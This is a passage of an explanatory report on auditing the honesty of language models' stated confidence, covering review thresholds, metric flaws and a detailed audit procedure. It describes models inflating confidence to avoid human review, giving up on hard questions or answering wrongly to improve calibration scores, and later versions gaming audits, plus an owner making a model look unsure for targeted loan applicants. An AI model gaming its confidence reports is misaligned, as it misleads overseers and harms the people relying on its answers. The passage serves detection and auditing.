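Yet they also found that whether an answer clears a threshold can depend on how the developer phrases the request. They kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for the chance that it was wrong. Between 4% and 9% of answers (four to nine answers) moved across an 80% threshold. Each model had made only eight or nine mistakes, so rephrasing could change the reviewers' workload by about as much as the mistakes themselves. The figures are rough because there were so few errors.

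Models can also err in opposite directions on the same task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude models were underconfident when naming the author of a text, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% when it was right 5% of the time. A confidence threshold chosen for one model may therefore be useless for another.

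### Readers who decide for themselves

In a chat, the reader often decides whether to check an answer, and its wording signals how confident the model is. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I'm certain" in their answers. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time on average across five languages, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 49%.

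They then showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with the beginning of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. In every language, people relied on confident wording often enough to risk accepting many wrong answers. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, which should have reduced reliance, but the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Earlier work that they cite found that people rely even more on replies with no expression of certainty than on strongly worded ones.

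This affects the model's incentives if its reward comes from readers' ratings or continued use. A confident reply that nobody checks may earn approval even when it is wrong, while readers who get a hedged reply look elsewhere. As with the review threshold, the developer then learns least about errors in the most confident answers.

### How much evidence there is for strategic reports

There is good evidence, including experiments by Tan et al. and Zeng et al., that training rewards can change how much doubt a model expresses. You et al. also trained three models on the costs of help, which reduced the points the models lost through poor decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions. But none of these experiments involved training a model whose stated confidence determined whether a person would review its answer.

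There is little direct evidence that routing distorts confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, a language model agent severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. The theory predicts this for an agent that gains from delegation, but many models are overconfident without that incentive. Attributing the inflation to the incentive would require comparing the same agent with and without it.

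In the help-seeking results, some models ask for help even when it guarantees a loss, which counts against the idea that today's models calculate their reports to suit the stated payoffs. They might still learn through reinforcement to report in ways that raise their score, without calculating. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising caution or confident brevity can change the mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers to questions of the same difficulty, so a request's tone may matter more than the payoffs it states.

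A model's stated confidence may be inaccurate because the model judges its own accuracy poorly, or because the consequences of the report shape what it reports. A developer can separate these explanations by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses prompts that state a penalty for errors and allow the model to abstain, and it varies only the penalty. A higher penalty should make the model abstain more often, but it should not change the model's stated confidence in the same answer.

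The developer of a system with a review threshold can train one copy of the model with the threshold at 80% and another with it at 70%. If the prospect of review affects the confidence the model states, stated confidences should cluster just above 80% in the first copy and just above 70% in the second. If the model merely misjudges its own ability, both copies would make similar errors.

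## Testing whether reported uncertainty is honest

A developer who can't retrain a model to see what its reports respond to has to judge them by their record. The usual test is the expected calibration error (ECE), the full name of the calibration error in the experiments above. The developer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

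ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is the calculation for 100 answers in three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.075 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.085. Seventy of the 100 answers are right, so the model could get an ECE of zero by stating 70% every time, like the forecaster who always announced a 30% chance of rain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both warn about this constant report. The Brier score, where lower is better, only slightly favours the varied confidences, at 0.204 compared with 0.210 for the constant report.

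That score of 0.204 consists of a calibration penalty (0.012), minus a credit for resolution (0.018), plus the 0.210 that the constant report costs. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin lies from the overall accuracy, and ECE ignores it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were too close to tell apart. Yet a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of its stated confidence. (The pooled ECEs come from a different set of questions for each signal.)

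### How a constant 50% beats the truth

A forecaster who always gives the same probability can score better than one who knows every true probability. Suppose 1,000 events have true probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 100%. One forecaster reports each probability exactly, and another says 50% every time. The table shows their average scores, where lower is better.

| Measure | Reports the true probability | Always says 50% |
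|---|---|---|
| ECE, 10 bins | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| ECE, 100 bins | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| ECE, no binning | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The truthful forecaster's ECE is entirely sampling error. With 100 bins, each bin holds about ten events. If each event has a 60% chance, it wouldn't be unusual for eight to happen, and ECE counts that as a gap of 20 percentage points. Without binning, every forecast value occurs only once, so ECE compares a forecast of 60% with an outcome of 0 or 100%. The constant forecaster puts all 1,000 events in one bin, where the chance errors mostly cancel.

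Other calibration measures have the same flaw. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that under ECE and the main alternatives to it, replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

The number of bins can also reverse a ranking of models. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of a small image classifier on 5,000 test images. With 2,000 bins, the more accurate checkpoints nearly always had lower ECE (a rank correlation of 0.97 between classification error and ECE), but with five bins they tended to have higher ECE (−0.28). With 2,000 bins, each bin holds only two or three images, so ECE mostly measures how noisy the outcomes are, and that noise falls as accuracy rises.

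### Measures that favour the truth

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities gets the lowest expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. The Brier score meets this condition, but it can't replace a calibration measure. It can be high because the forecasts were bad or because the events were hard to predict, and an auditor who sees only the score can't tell which.

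Hartline and colleagues found measures that are exactly truthful and still test calibration, provided that the forecaster makes all the forecasts before learning any outcome. In each bin, the auditor adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the sum, without dividing by the size of the bin. The squares from all the bins, added together and divided by N², give the error. For a truthful forecaster the differences are pure noise, and the variances of independent noise terms add up, so the expected error is

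Σ p(1 − p) / N²

however the events fall into bins. Any other forecaster pays the same amount plus the squared bias in each bin. The ordinary squared version of ECE divides by bin size, which is why it rewards a forecaster for pooling everything into one large bin.

Lu and colleagues' main measure, the averaged two-bin error, splits the forecasts at a boundary and averages the result over all possible boundaries. In the example with 1,000 events, it gives the truthful forecaster 0.00017 on average and the constant one 0.00025, which are their Brier scores divided by 1,000. Lu and colleagues prove that this relation holds for every calibrated forecaster, so the measure ranks calibrated forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does. Unlike the Brier score, it goes to zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows and stays above zero for a miscalibrated one.

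On a single test set, the calibration error can be much noisier than the Brier score. The constant forecaster gives every event the same probability, so all its events fall on the same side of any boundary and its error depends only on the share of events that happened. In about 59% of samples, that share is close enough to half to put the constant forecaster's error below the truthful forecaster's average error. With 1,000 events, the constant forecaster would almost never get a better Brier score than the truthful one. The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent. Ten questions about one document violate that assumption because a model tends to get them right or wrong together.

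#### Choosing the answer as well as the confidence

A truthful measure can still reward a bad answer if the forecaster also chooses what to forecast. Lu and colleagues give an example in which a classifier must pick one of several labels. Suppose there are ten, and the true chances are 50% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C. A truthful classifier picks A with 50% confidence, and its expected error is 0.25/N. If it instead reports 10% for every label and the tie-breaking rule selects C, its confidence is still accurate and its expected error falls to 0.09/N. Answering wrongly on purpose can therefore improve a model's score in evaluation, as it can in training.

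Lu and colleagues close this loophole by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by N. The totals become 0.75/N for A and 0.99/N for C. But the corrected error still depends on the number of bins. Its correlation with classification error fell from 0.998 with 2,000 bins to 0.27 with five, while the correlation for a version that checks each class separately stayed at 0.88 or above. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking guarantees may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because such models can be poorly calibrated.

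### Forecasts that arrive in sequence

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can cheat in another way. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example, adapted here to weather, in which a three-day cycle repeats. Day one has a 50% chance of rain, day two is always dry, and day three is always wet, so the truthful forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 cycles, the share of wet first days will miss 50% by a few percentage points, which gives the truthful forecaster an average ECE of about 0.013.

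A strategic forecaster also starts with 50%. If it rains, she says 50% again on day two, knowing that it will be dry. If it doesn't rain, she says 50% on day three, knowing that it will rain. It rains on exactly half of the days for which she says 50%, and her ECE is zero. Her Brier score is 0.167, twice the truthful forecaster's 0.083.

Haghtalab and colleagues discourage forecasters from misreporting to cancel out past misses by computing a smoothed calibration error on random subsets of the days. A forecaster doesn't know which of her past misses will count, so she can't reliably cancel them. Truthful forecasts then have an error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

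Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure can perfectly reward truthful forecasts if it also separates calibrated from miscalibrated ones. Suppose ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten certain successes. Once in 1,024 runs, on average, all ten tosses fail, and a truthful forecaster's record shows ten failures at 50%. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% during the certain successes has ten failures and ten successes at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. This version of the argument assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts, but the full proof does not.

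Such runs are so rare that the incentive to misreport can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the relative gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. These measures subtract an allowance for sampling error and add a small fraction of the Brier score.

Truthfulness is harder to get if the measure must also protect people who act on the forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) studies measures that limit how much anyone could lose by following the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. An existing measure of this kind rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao prove that no truthful measure can both give this protection and assign a low error to truthful forecasts of fair coins. The conflict largely disappears if random noise is added to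 the true probabilities, since the worst cases depend on probabilities that are exactly at a decision threshold.

The sequential problem does not arise in most tests of language models, because the model answers each question without learning which earlier answers were right. It could matter for an agent that gets feedback after every task and can see its own record.

### An owner who wants the model to look unsure

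A model's owner may want it to be badly calibrated for certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator, so the lender has its model report low confidence in their cases and sends them to a long, demanding review that many will abandon. The paper shows that an owner can train a model to lower its confidence for a chosen group while still ranking the right answer first, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

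The experiments used several datasets. In the loan data, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan.

| Task | Targeted share | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
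| Age from a photograph | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Objects in small images | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

ECE at least doubled every time, but the 0.12 rise in the last row is too large to come from the targeted images alone, because changing the confidence of 1% of the images can raise ECE by at most 0.02. Either the extra training also changed the model's confidence on other images, or the targeted images were more common in the test data. A careful owner might therefore raise the overall ECE by less than these figures suggest, so the gap at the targeted confidence level is a better warning sign.

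The proposed defence checks that gap in every bin. An auditor supplies a reference dataset with known outcomes, and the owner commits cryptographically to one model. A zero-knowledge proof then shows, without revealing the model's weights, that the confidences came from the committed model and that the gap in every bin is within an agreed limit. The auditor also needs evidence that the decisions customers receive come from the same model.

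The proof takes 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per case for the small networks used on loans and incomes. For the face-photograph network, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted cases. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of them, the distortion became much harder to detect. An owner who supplies the reference data could leave those cases out, so an auditor who suspects the owner has to collect the data independently. Failing the audit doesn't prove intent, since ordinary training often produces poorly calibrated models.

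### An audit of an on-device model

Calibration audits provide little evidence about whether a model assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis that includes the work on lenders, explains why better calibration alone can't fix a poor ranking of answers by confidence. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found an extreme case in Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers.

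On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. About 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. A classifier using 15 visible features of the wording, such as length, hedging and readability, could barely distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones.

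The model's ECE was 70 points, the worst of the four small models compared, but Pandey and colleagues attribute this partly to how ECE is calculated. When confidence hardly varies, ECE is roughly the average confidence minus the accuracy, so the figure mostly reflects that the model was right about 29% of the time. An app developer could bring the ECE close to zero by subtracting 70 points from every stated confidence, without making the model any better at flagging its mistakes. The confidence scores of the other three models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, also ranked answers at about chance level (47% to 52%).

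The model did have some information about its errors. When Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, agreement among them ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% of the time on trivia and 79% on mathematics, compared with 53% and 52% for stated confidence. Abstaining when the samples disagreed raised the accuracy of the remaining factual answers from 43% to 83%, but left only 28% of the questions answered, or about 29 of 103.

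The audit can't show how the confidence became so uniform, because Pandey and colleagues didn't examine the model's training. Rewarding only correctness produced a similar pattern in experiments by Damani and colleagues, but a model that never learned to state a confidence might look the same. Pandey and colleagues also didn't record the exact version of the model, and later versions may behave differently.

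### An audit procedure

Such an audit needs more than one metric. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model that tries has a 90% chance of getting an easy one right and a 30% chance of getting a hard one right. The table shows the long-run scores of five models. The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

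| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 81% |
| States 60% every time | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 50% |
| States 100% every time | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Gives up on hard questions and states 0% | 45% | 0 | 0.045 | 95% |
| States 30% on a chosen tenth of the easy questions too | 60% | 0.03 | 0.17 | 78% |

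The model that gives up on hard questions scores well on every measure except accuracy, as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. A developer can catch all four faulty models with the following steps.

1. Label a random sample of answers, whatever their stated confidence. If people check only the answers that a routing rule sends to them, a model that has learned to avoid review will look fine. A random sample exposes this, but it misses distortions in small groups. In a sample of 400, a group that makes up 1% of cases contributes about four answers.

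2. Score the sample with the Brier score as well as a calibration measure. The calibration measure catches the model that always states 100%, and the Brier score catches the one that always states 60%, if the developer compares it with the score of a constant forecast. The AUROC is a useful addition, but it can't replace either, because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. None of these scores detects a model that fails on purpose. (A variance output needs the Gaussian NLL and the separate checks for hidden failures instead.)

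3. Split the results by difficulty and by subgroup. The measure of difficulty has to come from outside the model, for example from human ratings, since a model that games its confidence would also distort the split. This step exposes a model that gives up on hard questions, as well as an owner who targets a group. In the last row of the table, the targeted cases share a bin with the hard questions, so the gap in that bin is only about 5 points. For the targeted cases alone it is 60 points, and 20 labels would be enough to see it, since about 18 answers would be right where the stated confidence implies six. Small groups therefore need extra labels. The step misses any group that the auditor didn't think to check, and checking 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about two false alarms.

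4. Compare the model's accuracy with that of a twin that had the same training without any reward for confidence. In the table, the twin would get 60% right and the model that gives up would get 45%. A small difference can have an innocent cause, because even a sound confidence reward weakens the incentive to learn hard questions. The comparison can't detect a model that distorts only its confidence and leaves its answers alone, and an outside auditor can't make it without the owner's help.

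5. Repeat the audit after each round of training, with new questions. Confidence can drift during self-training, so an audit of the first version says little about the fifth. If developers choose between versions by their audit results, the audit becomes part of the training signal and later versions may come to game it as well. Keeping some questions that nobody uses to choose a model guards against this. Repetition doesn't help if the model reports its confidence differently in tests than in use, which is a reason to draw the random sample from real traffic.
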